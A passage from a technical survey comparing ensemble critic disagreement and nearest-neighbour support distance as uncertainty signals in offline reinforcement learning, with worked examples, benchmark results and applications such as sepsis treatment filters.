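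Averaging the gap over neighbouring actions requires no more critics, but it reduces noise less than averaging the same number of independent gaps would. Each critic is a fairly smooth function, so neighbouring gaps tend to be small or large together.

### Errors that both critics share

These calculations assume independent critics. Twin critics usually have the same architecture, log and training target, and differ only in their starting weights. Their errors can therefore have a common part b as well as the separate parts ε₁ and ε₂:

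Q₁ = Q + b + ε₁ and Q₂ = Q + b + ε₂

The gap between the two critics' estimates is |ε₁ − ε₂|, because their shared error b cancels. At B, b is 3.05 and the separate errors are −0.05 and +0.05, so the gap is 0.10 although each estimate is off by about 3. If the critics' total errors have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the expected gap is 1.13σ√(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9 this is 0.36σ, so assuming the critics are independent would underestimate σ by about two-thirds.

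Adding critics gives a better estimate of how much their separate errors vary, but it doesn't measure b, the error they share. Whether a larger ensemble helps therefore depends on how much of the error is shared.

### Larger ensembles: SAC-N and EDAC

In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) tested how well offline learning works when taking the minimum over critics is the only penalty. They modified soft actor-critic (SAC), which normally has two critics and rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. Their version, SAC-N, has N critics and uses their minimum to train both the critics and the policy. If the critics' values are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, the expected minimum is m − cσ, where c is about 0.56 for two critics, 1.54 for ten and 3.04 for 500. Adding critics makes the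 penalty both larger and less noisy.

The table shows D4RL scores, averaged over six logs for each simulated robot, with the numbers of critics An and colleagues used. EDAC refines SAC-N.

| Robot | SAC, 2 critics | SAC-N, critics used | SAC-N, score | EDAC, critics used | EDAC, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 33.4 | 10 | 76.0 | 10 | 75.6 |
| Walker2d | 5.1 | 20 (100 for expert data) | 84.5 | 10 | 87.6 |
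| Hopper | 10.1 | 200 or 500 | 92.8 | 50 | 92.4 |

Two critics were clearly too few on most of these logs. On the medium Hopper data, SAC with its two critics scored 0.8, while SAC-N with 500 scored 100.3. The complete training history of a HalfCheetah agent was an exception, as two critics scored 86.8, slightly more than ten critics did. The numbers of critics in the table come from tuning and are not minimums. Five critics or fewer were enough on the logs that contained an agent's training history, even for Hopper. These logs hold a wide variety of actions, so the critics may have to extrapolate less. For a simulated robotic hand, An and colleagues used 100 critics with SAC-N and 20 or 50 with EDAC, but only the pen-handling tasks gave meaningful scores.

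They also measured how much taking the minimum penalizes different actions. While training ten critics on the medium HalfCheetah log, they compared actions from the behaviour policy with actions drawn uniformly at random. The random actions received a much larger penalty throughout training, and their values had a larger standard deviation. This is a fairly easy test, because a random action is usually very different from a competent one. It also does not show whether the penalty matched the size of the error.

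The need for hundreds of critics on Hopper led them to examine gradients. The gradient of a critic with respect to the action shows how its value changes as the action changes. Suppose all critics agree at a logged action a, and the policy moves a short distance k in direction w. The value from critic j changes by about k⟨w, gⱼ⟩, where gⱼ is its gradient and the brackets denote the inner product. The variance among the critics is therefore about

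k² wᵀ Var(g) w

If the gradients are nearly parallel, there is a direction in which this variance is tiny, and the penalty hardly holds the policy back.

With two critics the problem is worse, since the gap is about k|⟨w, g₁ − g₂⟩|. This is zero in every direction perpendicular to g₁ − g₂, and with six action coordinates there are five independent directions of this kind. For example, two critics might have gradients (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) over two action coordinates. Changing the second coordinate opens a gap of 1.2 per unit, while changing the first raises both values by 0.8 per unit and opens no gap. When the gradients are equally long, as here, the average value always rises fastest in a direction with no gap, and a policy trained on the average would move in that direction.

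EDAC adds a term to the critics' loss that penalizes similar gradients at logged actions. With 50 critics on the medium Hopper log, the score was 7.3 without this term and 101.6 at the chosen weight, but fell to 75.5 at five times that weight. Simply forcing the critics to disagree at logged actions did not work. To be a useful signal, disagreement must differ clearly between familiar and unfamiliar actions, and a large average gap does not ensure this. On expert Walker2d data, forced disagreement produced a standard deviation of 10.6 for logged actions and 15.1 for random ones, and a return of 368. EDAC's standard deviations were 1.2 and 10.5, and its return was 5,236.

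### Shared and independent targets

SAC-N, like TD3, trains all its critics towards the same target. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) argue that this is a basic flaw. They recommend computing each critic's targets from its own estimates and applying pessimism only when training the policy.

With a shared target, an error that travels back from a later step can leave no gap between the critics. In the four-action example, suppose a logged transition has a reward of 0 and leads to a state where the policy would choose C, with γ = 0.99. The minimum at C is 5, so the shared target is 4.95. If both critics fit it, their gap at the logged pair is zero, although the true value is only 1.98. With independent targets, the critics would learn 8.91 and 4.95, and the gap of 3.96 would indicate uncertainty at a later step. The shared target is still somewhat conservative because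 it uses the lower value.

Ghasemipour and colleagues make a stronger claim as well: a shared pessimistic target can produce optimistic values. They analyse very wide networks and a fixed policy, and use the mean minus the standard deviation as the pessimistic value. Let e be the part of a critic's estimate at the next state-action pairs that still depends on its starting weights after training. Let C be a matrix that describes how similar these next pairs are to the logged ones. Errors then spread through the matrix M = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …, and the final penalties are

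independent targets: √E[(Me)²]

shared targets: M√E[e²]

with squares and roots taken entry by entry. With independent targets, the errors spread first and the standard deviation comes afterwards, so the penalty cannot be negative. With shared targets, the order is reversed. Some entries of M may be negative, and then the penalty can be negative too, which makes it a bonus. For example, take two uncorrelated errors with standard deviations 1 and 3, which enter a value with weights 1 and −0.5. Independent targets give a penalty of √(1 + 2.25), or 1.8. Shared targets give 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and subtracting that raises the value by 0.5.

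They simulated small random problems with linear critics to show that this can happen. Of 1,000 runs, 221 met the condition for stable training and gave a bonus to at least one state-action pair. Each problem had only 25 transitions but 60 input variables, so this rate is weak evidence of how often real logs would cause the problem.

The MSG algorithm trains each critic on its own targets, then trains the policy on the mean of the critics' estimates minus four or eight standard deviations. In some tasks, training also lowered the values of the policy's actions relative to logged ones. The strongest evidence comes from mazes where a simulated four-legged robot has to combine parts of different logged routes and gets a reward only at the goal. In the two largest mazes, MSG scored 72.6 and 71.4 with 64 critics, and 46.8 and 58.2 with four. The best earlier method listed in the paper scored 39.6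 and 47.5. Switching to shared targets, which changes two lines of code, made the agent fail completely with either number of critics.

For HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, the evidence is less clear. With four critics, training on the shared minimum did as well as MSG. With 64, it did much worse on seven of twelve logs. But An and colleagues got excellent scores from a shared minimum with up to 500 critics. They tuned the number of critics to each robot, while the 64-critic comparison kept it fixed, which may explain part of the difference. Independent targets seem to matter most when rewards are far away and value estimates have to be passed back through many steps.

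### What has changed since

Recent work has mostly tried to make better use of the ensemble or reduce the computation it needs. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* introduces epistemic robust SAC (ERSAC) for tasks with discrete actions. The paper shows that SAC-N treats each action separately, as if the worst value for every action could occur at once. Suppose one critic gives two actions the values 5 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 5. A policy that chooses each action with equal probability is worth 3 according to either critic, but SAC-N takes the minimum for each action and gets 1. ERSAC instead considers the values of all actions jointly. One version uses the worst case over all weighted averages of the critics, which is 3 in this example. Another fits an ellipsoid to the critics' values and uses the worst point inside it.

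The per-action gap has the same weakness. If critic 2 is 4 higher than critic 1 for every action in a state, every gap is 4, even though both critics rank the actions identically.

ERSAC helped most when data were scarce. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, SAC-N scored 69 with 1,000 transitions and the ellipsoid version of ERSAC scored 97. With 100,000, they scored 98 and 104. On CartPole, a simpler balancing task, the difference was only three points with 1,000 transitions and disappeared with 100,000. In two small tabular problems, an ellipsoid that covered 90% of the critics did slightly better with little data than one that covered all of them, perhaps because it ignored outliers.

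A variant of ERSAC replaces the ensemble of critics with an Epinet, a single network that takes a vector of random numbers as an extra input and produces different value estimates for different vectors. Part of the Epinet has random weights that are never trained, which keeps the estimates varied where data are scarce. Training also adds different artificial noise to the target for each vector. On LunarLander with 1,000 transitions, this variant matched the ellipsoid ensemble.

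Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make critic ensembles more efficient in another way. Their critics share one large weight matrix per layer, and each critic rescales it with two short vectors of its own. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, each additional critic needs only 512 weights, compared with 65,536 for a separate critic. With between 2 and 20 critics, the method averaged 83.6 on 15 D4RL datasets, compared with 71.2 for EDAC with ten critics. However, the method also rewards the policy for choosing logged actions, so the score does not isolate the benefit of disagreement.

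Ghasemipour and colleagues had already tried this kind of weight sharing with independent targets. It did reasonably well on the simple robots but failed in the mazes under most settings. Nguyen and colleagues tested only HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, so their results do not show that weight-sharing ensembles now work on the harder tasks. The argument about shared targets has not changed common practice either. ERSAC, Nguyen and colleagues' method, and Soffair and Katz's method all still train their critics towards a common pessimistic target.

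### What else changes the gap

The gap is in units of return, so it depends on the reward scale. If all rewards were ten times as large, the gap between two fully trained critics would be about ten times as large too. A threshold of 1 may therefore be strict in one task and meaningless in another. Dividing the gap by the typical gap on held-out logged state-action pairs makes it easier to interpret, provided both gaps come from the same two trained critics.

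The gap between the two critics changes during training. It initially comes from their different random weights, and training on a shared target then brings their estimates closer on logged state-action pairs. The ERSAC paper notes that without regularization, such as stopping early or adding a fixed random component, training on a common target can reduce a distribution of critics to a single value. Away from the data, nothing directly forces the critics to agree, but their shared architecture may still make them converge. A threshold chosen at one point in training may therefore flag a very different share of actions later.

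Layer normalization also affects the gap. It rescales the activity in a layer separately for each input, and Soffair and Katz describe it as a way to stabilize training. When it comes just before a critic's final linear layer, it also limits how large the output can be for any action. This may prevent exploding values, but it can also shrink the gap at remote actions without adding any information about them. Critics with and without normalization therefore need separate gap thresholds.

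Noisy outcomes can widen or narrow the gap between the critics. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that the variance of a value estimate grows with the variance of future rewards, and the ERSAC paper warns that ensembles often mix epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty. Random rewards can keep two critics fluctuating around their target, which widens the gap even when the average return is well known. But if both critics closely fit the same few noisy records, they learn the same wrong average, which narrows the gap. In Ghasemipour and colleagues' formulas for very wide networks, the penalty depends on the starting weights and on which state-action pairs the log contains, but not on the rewards.

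In the earlier example, the average of four returns has a standard error of 5, yet two critics that fit all four records exactly would give the same estimate. If each critic instead trained on its own random resample of the four records, their estimates would typically differ by four or five points. Resampling reveals this sampling uncertainty, but each critic then trains on less of an already small log.

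## Where the two signals agree, where they part, and what both miss

Support distance depends only on where the logged pairs lie and twin-critic disagreement only on the outputs of two networks, so either can be high while the other is low. The four invented candidates in the table cover all four combinations. An action counts as far if it is more than 0.1 from the nearest logged action (k = 1), which is twice the log's typical spacing of 0.05. The critics count as disagreeing if their gap exceeds 1.

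| Candidate | Distance | Gap | Combination | Error of critic 1 | Error of critic 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.2 | near, agree | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.1 | far, agree | +3.0 | +3.1 |
| C | 0.25 | 4.0 | far, disagree | +7.0 | +3.0 |
| D | 0.00 | 3.5 | near, disagree | +0.5 | +4.0 |

Nguyen and colleagues share the usual expectation that critics agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce. A and C fit this expectation, but B and D do not.

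### What caused each reading, and what data would change it

At A, five logged actions lie close together and have consistent outcomes, so both critics learn nearly the same value. The reading would change only if new records near 0.22 had very different outcomes.

The log contains no records above 0.70, so the two critics extrapolate differently at C. A few records near 0.95 would bring the distance close to zero and pull both critics towards the true value of 2. More records between 0.10 and 0.30 would not change the distance and would have no reliable effect on the gap between the critics.

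Longer training may not close the gap at C either. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on learning from the logs of several related tasks, gives conditions under which disagreement away from the data persists for the rest of training. The proof measures how far the ensemble members' predictions are from their average. If that distance is 2 and the remaining changes to the networks' weights can reduce it by at most 1.5, at least 0.5 is left. On familiar inputs, training directly reduces the disagreement, which can vanish. The theorem covers networks that predict the next state, not critics. It also requires a large enough disagreement to begin with, so it doesn't apply at B.

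B lies in the gap between the main cluster and the isolated action at 0.70. Both critics fit a similar smooth curve across the gap and miss a dip in the true value. A single record at 0.50 would reduce the distance to zero and, if its outcome were typical, pull both estimates down towards 3. Without that record, only the distance indicates uncertainty, and it would be just as large if the true value were 6 and both critics were right.

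D has the opposite problem. Suppose the average return at 0.70 is 5, but the one logged outcome happened to be 9. Critic 2 reproduces the 9, while critic 1 stays closer to the values in the main cluster. Repeating the action would correct the critics but couldn't reduce the distance, which is already zero.

*Dynamic Uncertainty Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of signal. A density model determines which of the policy's actions to penalize, and the spread of a Q-ensemble sets the size of the penalty. If the density model selected both B and C, whose gaps are 0.1 and 4.0, the penalty at B would start at one-fortieth of the penalty at C. Detecting that B is remote does little good if the critics' agreement then sets its penalty close to zero.

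### Smoothed distance compared with ensembles

Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, study distance as a quantity that a planner can reduce by following its gradient. The ordinary nearest-neighbour distance has kinks where one record takes over from another as the nearest. They smooth these out with

d_σ(x)² = −σ² log Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + c

where x is the new point, the xᵢ are the logged points and c is a constant that keeps the result positive. The parameter σ sets how far a record's influence reaches. As σ approaches 0, the formula gives half the squared distance to the nearest record.

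In the four-action example, we can use σ = 0.1 and set c so that six identical records would give a distance of zero at their location. Converted back to ordinary distances, the results are 0.09 for A, 0.19 for D, 0.24 for B and 0.31 for C. D no longer looks safer than A, because only one record supports D. At σ = 0.01, the distances are 0.03 for A and 0.02 for D, so D looks safer again.

Suh and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a gradually decreasing σ almost always leads to a logged point. Ensemble disagreement has no such guarantee, because it can have a minimum far from the data, as in the earlier example, where the two critics cross at about 0.82.

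Their second result is a version of the Lipschitz bound on error that replaces L + L′ with the steepness of the error itself, which can be smaller. They suggest estimating this steepness from pairs of logged points, by dividing the difference between their errors by the distance between them. This works for a model that predicts the next state, because the log records the actual next state, but it does not carry over directly to critics, whose errors are unknown. Steepness measured inside the data may also underestimate the steepness outside it.

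The one-dimensional comparison fits a function to a few points and plots three uncertainty measures: distance, a two-member ensemble, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error bar to each prediction. All three underestimated the true error to some degree. The ensemble did so unpredictably, and its uncertainty estimate dipped in places away from the data. The comparison is relevant here because twin critics are also a pair, but it is an illustration without numerical scores.

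Numerical results are available for a larger test, in which planners had to move a dot across a 32 × 32 pixel image. Each control was also an image of the same size, so a 15-step plan had 15,360 variables. The planners used a model trained on 200,000 random samples. Lower costs are better.

| Uncertainty penalty | Search method | Cost of the plan | Cost when carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed distance | gradient | 88 | 125 |
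| None | gradient | 0.8 | 1,862 |
| Ensemble of 10 | gradient | 4,032 | 1,380 |
| Ensemble of 5 | random sampling | 2,245 | 2,902 |

Without a penalty, the planner exploited errors in the model and produced a plan that the model scored as almost perfect. With the ensembles, the plan scored poorly even by the model's own predictions, so the search had failed regardless of the model's accuracy. The result is evidence that disagreement is hard to minimize over thousands of variables, but it tells us little about a monitor, which only has to compute the disagreement at one action. The planner also used a network trained to output the distance's gradient instead of calculating the distance exactly.

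Suh and colleagues' planner scored higher than MOPO on seven of nine D4RL logs. MOPO learns a simulator from the log and penalizes uncertain predictions, but it measures uncertainty by the largest spread any ensemble member predicts, not by the disagreement between members. The baseline scores were also low. Suh and colleagues list 17.8 for MOPO on medium Walker2d data, while *VIPO* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) lists 84.1 for a version retrained on newer data. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their method discourages extrapolation even when networks have learned a pattern that holds beyond the data. They did not test it where outcomes are random, as they are at D.

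### Distance in the features of a random network

*DARL* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) compares nearest-neighbour distance with ensembles more directly. To speed up the search, it passes each state-action pair through a small network with random, untrained weights and measures distances between the outputs. It avoids the critic's features because these change during training and may discard differences that matter. Limits on each layer are meant to keep distances between outputs roughly in line with distances between inputs. However, the network has fewer than ten outputs, while a Hopper state-action pair has 14 coordinates, so it can't keep all different inputs apart.

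In their toy task, the state is a position on a line and the action is the distance moved. The log has 20,000 samples, with actions clustered around +1 and −1. They compared their measure with three others:

- Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and measures how much the output varies, gave similar uncertainty almost everywhere.
- An ensemble recognized unfamiliar states but not unfamiliar actions.
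- A variational autoencoder, which treats an action as unfamiliar if it reconstructs the action badly, missed the empty region between the clusters.

Only DARL's distance was low near the data and high elsewhere.

This test is partly circular, because Zhang and colleagues judge each measure by whether it rises with distance from the data and do not compare it with prediction errors. In this task, a network that predicts the next position could learn from the two clusters that the agent moves by exactly the value of the action. High confidence about an action of 0.5 would then be justified, but the test would count it as a failure.

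The second test has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the logged actions in two Hopper datasets, at scales of 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and normalized each measure so that its median at the smallest scale was 1. DARL's distance rose clearly at a scale of 0.1, while the ensemble measure did not detect small noise and the dropout measure hardly changed. Moving actions away from the logged ones almost guarantees that a distance will rise. The test did not measure whether the critics' values became less accurate, and a small change to an action may barely affect its value.

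DARL's distance also did well on two standard anomaly-detection datasets with labeled anomalies. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed anomalies and false alarms, was 0.988 on one and 0.727 on the other, compared with 0.984 and 0.745 for GOAD, a specialized detector. These results suggest that the distance can find unusual records, but the comparison included no ensemble.

Zhang and colleagues also object that ensembles are sensitive to randomness in outcomes, which they consider unnecessary in offline learning. This sensitivity is useful at D because critic 2's estimate reflects one lucky outcome rather than the average.

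### What later tests found

In *SUMO*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2024) compared distance-based and ensemble-based uncertainty estimates with actual prediction errors. They trained networks on 15 D4RL logs to predict the next state. For each log, they ran a policy inside the learned model for 100 steps from each of 100 logged states. They then tried the resulting 10,000 state-action pairs in the real simulator and measured the error in each predicted next state.

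The distance had an average Spearman correlation of 0.83 with these prediction errors, compared with 0.71 for the largest difference between two ensemble members. This supports DARL's conclusion less than it appears to, because the distance was measured between logged triples of state, action and next state and new triples that contained the predicted next state. A wildly wrong prediction probably lies far from the logged data, so the distance partly measures the error itself. A monitor that checks a critic's value before an action has only the state and action to compare with the log.

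Qiao and colleagues also tried distance on state-action pairs alone, using six of the logs. The average correlation fell to 0.63, compared with 0.70 for ensemble disagreement on the same logs, and disagreement had the higher correlation on five of the six. These results are evidence against the claim that ensembles are untrustworthy in general, but they do not show that support distance, as defined here, is better. The number of neighbours made little difference when the next state was included, with average correlations of 0.83, 0.82 and 0.81 for k = 1, 5 and 10.

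Over a 100-step run, errors accumulate and states tend to drift away from the log, so part of both signals' correlation with these errors may come from the number of steps taken. Next-state errors also differ from value errors, since a large error in a joint angle may not affect the return, while a small one may determine whether the robot falls.

Chen and colleagues tested whether uncertainty rose when they removed data. They picked 1,000 transitions from a Walker2d log of about 300,000, found all similar ones, and removed between 0 and 100% of this group of 49,952. MOPO's uncertainty hardly changed when the models were retrained, but the same measure rose steadily with models trained by their own method. Because that measure is the largest predicted spread, the result does not count against disagreement. Repeating the experiment with twin critics would show whether their gap responds to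 missing data of the kind that separates A from B. Nearest-neighbour distance can't fall when records are removed, so it would pass this test almost automatically.

*Beyond Penalization* (2026) compares a five-network ensemble, dropout and an autoencoder with a diffusion-based detector on another one-dimensional task. The agent moves towards zero and its reward is minus its distance from zero, so the true Q-function can be calculated. A task like this would let researchers compare support distance and the twin-critic gap directly with the critics' real errors, although results from one dimension might not hold for a robot or a patient.

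### The best case for each signal

Distance does not depend on the critics, so it is unaffected when both make the same mistake, as at B, or when a shared training target hides an error from a later step. A user can calculate it before training a critic, and it does not change during training. Qiao and colleagues cite this stability as an advantage over ensembles, whose uncertainty depends on how training went. Distance also gives an explanation that people can check, because a physician can look at the nearest logged cases and judge whether they resemble the current one.

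The best argument for disagreement is that it can reflect how steeply the value changes, which distance does not measure. Two critics fitted to a flat region are unlikely to diverge much, while in a steep region small differences between them can produce a large gap in their estimates. Disagreement can therefore help identify extrapolation that is probably harmless, but only where the data show the steepness, which they do not at B.

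Twin-critic disagreement is measured in units of return, so it can be compared with the difference between two actions' values. If one action appears better by 5 and the critics differ by 0.2 on each, the disagreement is no reason to change the choice. If the advantage is only 0.1, the same disagreement makes the ranking doubtful. A support distance of 0.2 cannot be compared this way without an estimate of how quickly the value changes with distance. Critics may also learn to ignore irrelevant measurements that would dominate a distance, although with little data they may rely on them instead.

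### Errors that neither signal can detect

When support distance is low and the critics agree, as at A, we know only that the log contains similar records and that both critics learned much the same thing from them. This combination looks safest, but the value estimate will still be wrong if the records are misleading.

One way this happens is through hidden confounding, where the log does not record a factor that affects both the decision and the outcome. In this invented example, physicians give a drug mainly to severely ill patients, but the log does not record severity. The cells show how many patients recovered.

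| Treatment | Severe cases | Mild cases | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 45 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 54 of 100 |
| No drug | 3 of 10 | 63 of 90 | 66 of 100 |

The drug raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in both severity groups, but in the log as a whole it appears to lower the rate by 12. Both treatments are common, so their support distances are small. Two critics trained on this log would both estimate that the drug is harmful. A log a hundred times larger would make their estimates more consistent but no more accurate. Recording severity or running a trial that assigns the drug at random would correct the mistake.

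*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) says that many offline methods overlook hidden confounding. It deals with cases where the log alone cannot settle how large the resulting bias is. It proposes a separate measure, delphic uncertainty, which estimates the uncertainty due to confounding and steers the policy away from actions where that uncertainty is high. A separate measure is needed because neither more neighbours nor closer agreement between critics can make up for a variable that nobody recorded.

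Neither signal can detect a wrong reward. Suppose a hospital rewards discharge within seven days and does not count readmissions. Sending patients home too early then earns a high reward, and both critics learn to assign it a high value. They may agree because both accurately predict the recorded reward. Support distance is computed without the reward, so it can't reflect the mistake either.

Poisoned data can suppress both warnings. Suppose an attacker adds 50 records of action 0.95 to the example log, each with a return of 9. The distance at C drops from 0.25 to zero, and if both critics fit the new records, the gap between them drops from 4 to almost nothing. Both values are then 7 too high. The false records count as support because support is defined by whatever is in the log. Poisoning is easier to notice where genuine records of the same action exist, because the conflicting outcomes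 may make the critics disagree, as at D. An attacker would do better to choose an action that the genuine log lacks. This follows from how the signals are defined. How easily an attack would work on a real system depends on who can write to the log and what other checks exist.

Both signals can also miss a change in the environment after training if its states still look familiar. For example, a pharmacy might switch to a preparation twice as strong without changing how the dose appears in the record. The patient's measurements and the proposed dose would still resemble logged ones, and the critics would return the same values as before, because neither signal uses the outcome of the current decision. Distance may rise later if the stronger drug pushes patients into unusual states, but the harm may have begun by then. Qiao and colleagues include predicted next states in the distance. A monitor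 that used the observed next state instead could reveal the change sooner, though only after the first dose.

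## Turning the signals into penalties, filters and hand-over rules

An uncertainty signal can be used during training or at decision time. In training, it serves as a penalty that lowers the estimated value of doubtful actions, so the policy learns to avoid them. At decision time, it flags some of the trained policy's actions. The system can then drop a flagged action, replace it with a fallback or send the decision to a person. Logged data gives only limited guidance on how to set the penalty weight or the cutoff for flagging.

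### Penalties during training

SAC-N and EDAC penalize disagreement, while PRDC and the sepsis guard penalize distance. Two methods from 2026 add one of these signals to implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never evaluates actions outside the log.

IQL learns a value V(s) for each state and trains the critic towards r + γV(s′). V(s) is an expectile of the critic's values for the logged actions, which is a weighted average that gives weight τ to values above it and 1 − τ to values below it. If two equally common actions are worth 0 and 10, V(s) is 5 with τ = 0.5 and 9 with τ = 0.9. The policy learns to imitate the logged actions, giving most weight to those whose value exceeds V(s).

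Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, adds support distance to IQL under the name Geometric Pessimism. For each logged pair, let D be the mean distance to its ten nearest logged pairs. Let c be the 30th percentile of these distances and m the median of |D − c|. The method subtracts a penalty from the pair's reward:

U = max(0, (D − c)/m)

r′ = r − λ(2 − 1.5/(1 + U))U

The weight λ scales the penalties. A pair with U = 1 loses 1.25λ, and one with U = 4 loses 6.8λ. The program computes all penalties once, beforehand, so they hardly slow training down.

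We apply the formula to the six logged actions of the invented example, using two neighbours instead of ten and not counting an action as its own neighbour. The actions at 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 lose no reward, those at 0.10 and 0.30 lose 3λ, and the isolated one at 0.70 loses about 59λ. Candidates B (0.50) and C (0.95) get no penalty because they are not in the log and IQL never evaluates them. So the penalty makes the policy less likely to copy rare actions, including good ones such as D, but does not correct the values of unseen actions. By design, about 70% of logged pairs lose some reward.

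Because the penalty is part of the reward, it also lowers the value of earlier actions that lead into regions with little data. This could backfire in tasks where an episode can end early. For example, if falling ends the episode and the penalties exceed the reward for staying upright, the policy gets a higher return by falling over.

On logs of an agent's training history, Wanjari's method raised plain IQL's Hopper score from 80.1 to 98.9. It made little difference for Walker2d (80.2 to 82.1) or HalfCheetah (43.7 to 42.5). Plain IQL's Hopper scores had a standard deviation of 21.8 over five runs, so the 19-point gain could be partly luck. Published scores for plain IQL on the same Hopper log are higher. One list gives 97.4, which would reduce the gain to 1.5 points.

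Wanjari also trained both methods on sepsis records from MIMIC-III, a public intensive-care database. The penalized policy's actions had an estimated value 0.014 higher than the clinicians', while plain IQL's was 0.017 lower. These estimates do not show that patients would do better with the penalty, because each came from the policy's own critic and the two critics were trained on different rewards. With the penalty, agreement with clinicians fell from 69% to 64% overall but rose from 75% to 86% in the last steps of treatment. Those steps include the final ones for patients who died.

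The paper's proof covers a different penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the distance to the nearest logged pair from the critic's estimate. If the multiple is large enough, the result is a lower bound on the true value away from the data. The implemented method penalizes only logged pairs, where that distance is zero.

Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, uses disagreement instead, but between several estimates of V(s) rather than between twin critics. Let V̄(s) be their mean and σ(s) their standard deviation. The critic's target becomes r + γ(V̄(s′) − κσ(s′)), and the disagreement also sets a separate τ for each state:

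u(s) = σ(s)/q

τ(s) = τ_min + (τ_max − τ_min)/(1 + e^(5(u(s) − 1)))

With τ between 0.5 and 0.9, as in most of the experiments, u = 0.5 gives τ = 0.87 and u = 1.5 gives τ = 0.53. Higher disagreement moves V(s) away from the value of the best logged action and towards the average value of the logged actions. Since u depends only on the state, it is the same for a doubtful action and a familiar one in that state.

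The constant q comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out data to set cutoffs with a known error rate. Upadhyay holds out 20% of the log, measures how far V̄(s) is from r + γV̄(s′) for each transition, and takes the 90th percentile as q. This guarantees a mismatch of at most q for at least 90% of new transitions from the same source. The guarantee does not cover σ(s), which is a different quantity. Dividing by q makes tasks with different reward scales comparable but does not change the ranking of states.

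UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine D4RL logs, compared with 81.6 for IQL and 92.9 for EDAC, and it beat IQL on every log. However, Upadhyay chose κ separately for each task, and an ablation on four logs with one random seed showed little benefit from calibration. With κ = 1 throughout, the average was 48.0 with calibration and 45.2 without it, but on the Hopper training-history log the scores were 13.7 with calibration and 16.1 without it. Upadhyay credits calibration with raising the 16.1 to 59.3, but the 59.3 came from a run with κ = 0. A version with only one estimate per expectile level, and so no disagreement, averaged 59.1, compared with 59.4 for the full method.

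### Switching to an imitation policy

Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2025), in *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave training unchanged and choose between two trained policies at every step. One is TD3-N, a version of TD3 that here has ten critics, and the other imitates the logged actions.

1. Each policy proposes an action for the current state.
2. The ten critics value both actions, and the program takes the median value of each.
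3. The program subtracts f standard deviations of the ten values from the median for TD3-N's action. The imitation policy's action gets no penalty.
4. If the penalized value is at least as high as the imitation action's value, the system carries out TD3-N's action. Otherwise it carries out the imitation policy's action.

The weight f depends on the log:

f = m(1 − e^(−α/σ_D))

Here m and α are settings, and σ_D is the standard deviation of the logged episodes' returns divided by the highest return. A log of similar episodes gives a small σ_D and a heavy penalty. Neggatu and colleagues call σ_D a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, but returns can also vary because several policies produced the log.

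Suppose the imitation policy proposes A in the four-action example, and we treat the twin critics as the ensemble. The rule replaces C with A once f exceeds 0.95, and replaces D with A once f exceeds 1.23. It would replace B only if f exceeded 19, because the critics agree so closely on B.

The table gives normalized scores for a selection of logs.

| Log | Imitation alone | TD3-N alone | Switching |
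|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, training history | 26.6 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| Hopper, medium and expert mixed | 51.3 | 61.5 | 88.6 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.6 | 75.5 | 94.7 |
| Walker2d, expert | 108.2 | 26.7 | 105.4 |
| Hopper, expert | 110.6 | 5.3 | 37.8 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 0 | 0 | 41.0 |

On most of these logs, switching roughly matched the better policy or outperformed both. The maze result shows that the rule does more than select the better policy, since neither policy ever reached the goal alone. Perhaps imitation brings the robot back to familiar places, from which TD3-N can make progress.

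The rule's clear failure was on the expert Hopper log. The fallback, imitation, would have scored 110.6 alone, but the rule chose TD3-N's actions often enough to lower the score to 37.8. Neggatu and colleagues observed that critics trained on such narrow data were overconfident outside it, which is the problem at B on a larger scale. Making the penalty depend on the variety of the log helped only somewhat, as a fixed weight scored 25. Neggatu and colleagues suggest that EDAC's more diverse critics might help, though with somewhat worse results on other logs.

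### A filter for sepsis treatments

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses twin-critic disagreement to filter candidate treatments. The system chooses among 25 combinations of five vasopressor and five fluid levels every four hours.

1. A language model trained to imitate clinicians assigns a probability to each combination, and the system draws eight candidates, possibly with repeats.
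2. Three networks score each candidate. Each network has two critic outputs, and the program averages each output over the three networks. The gap is the difference between the two averages, and the value is the lower one.
3. The system drops candidates whose gap exceeds a cutoff, which is the 75th percentile of the gaps at logged pairs from 450 validation patients.
4. If no candidate passes, the system restores all of them.
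5. The system recommends the remaining candidate with the highest value.

Averaging over the networks can hide disagreement between them. If the three networks estimate a treatment's value as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on both outputs, each output averages 0.5 and the gap between the two averages is zero.

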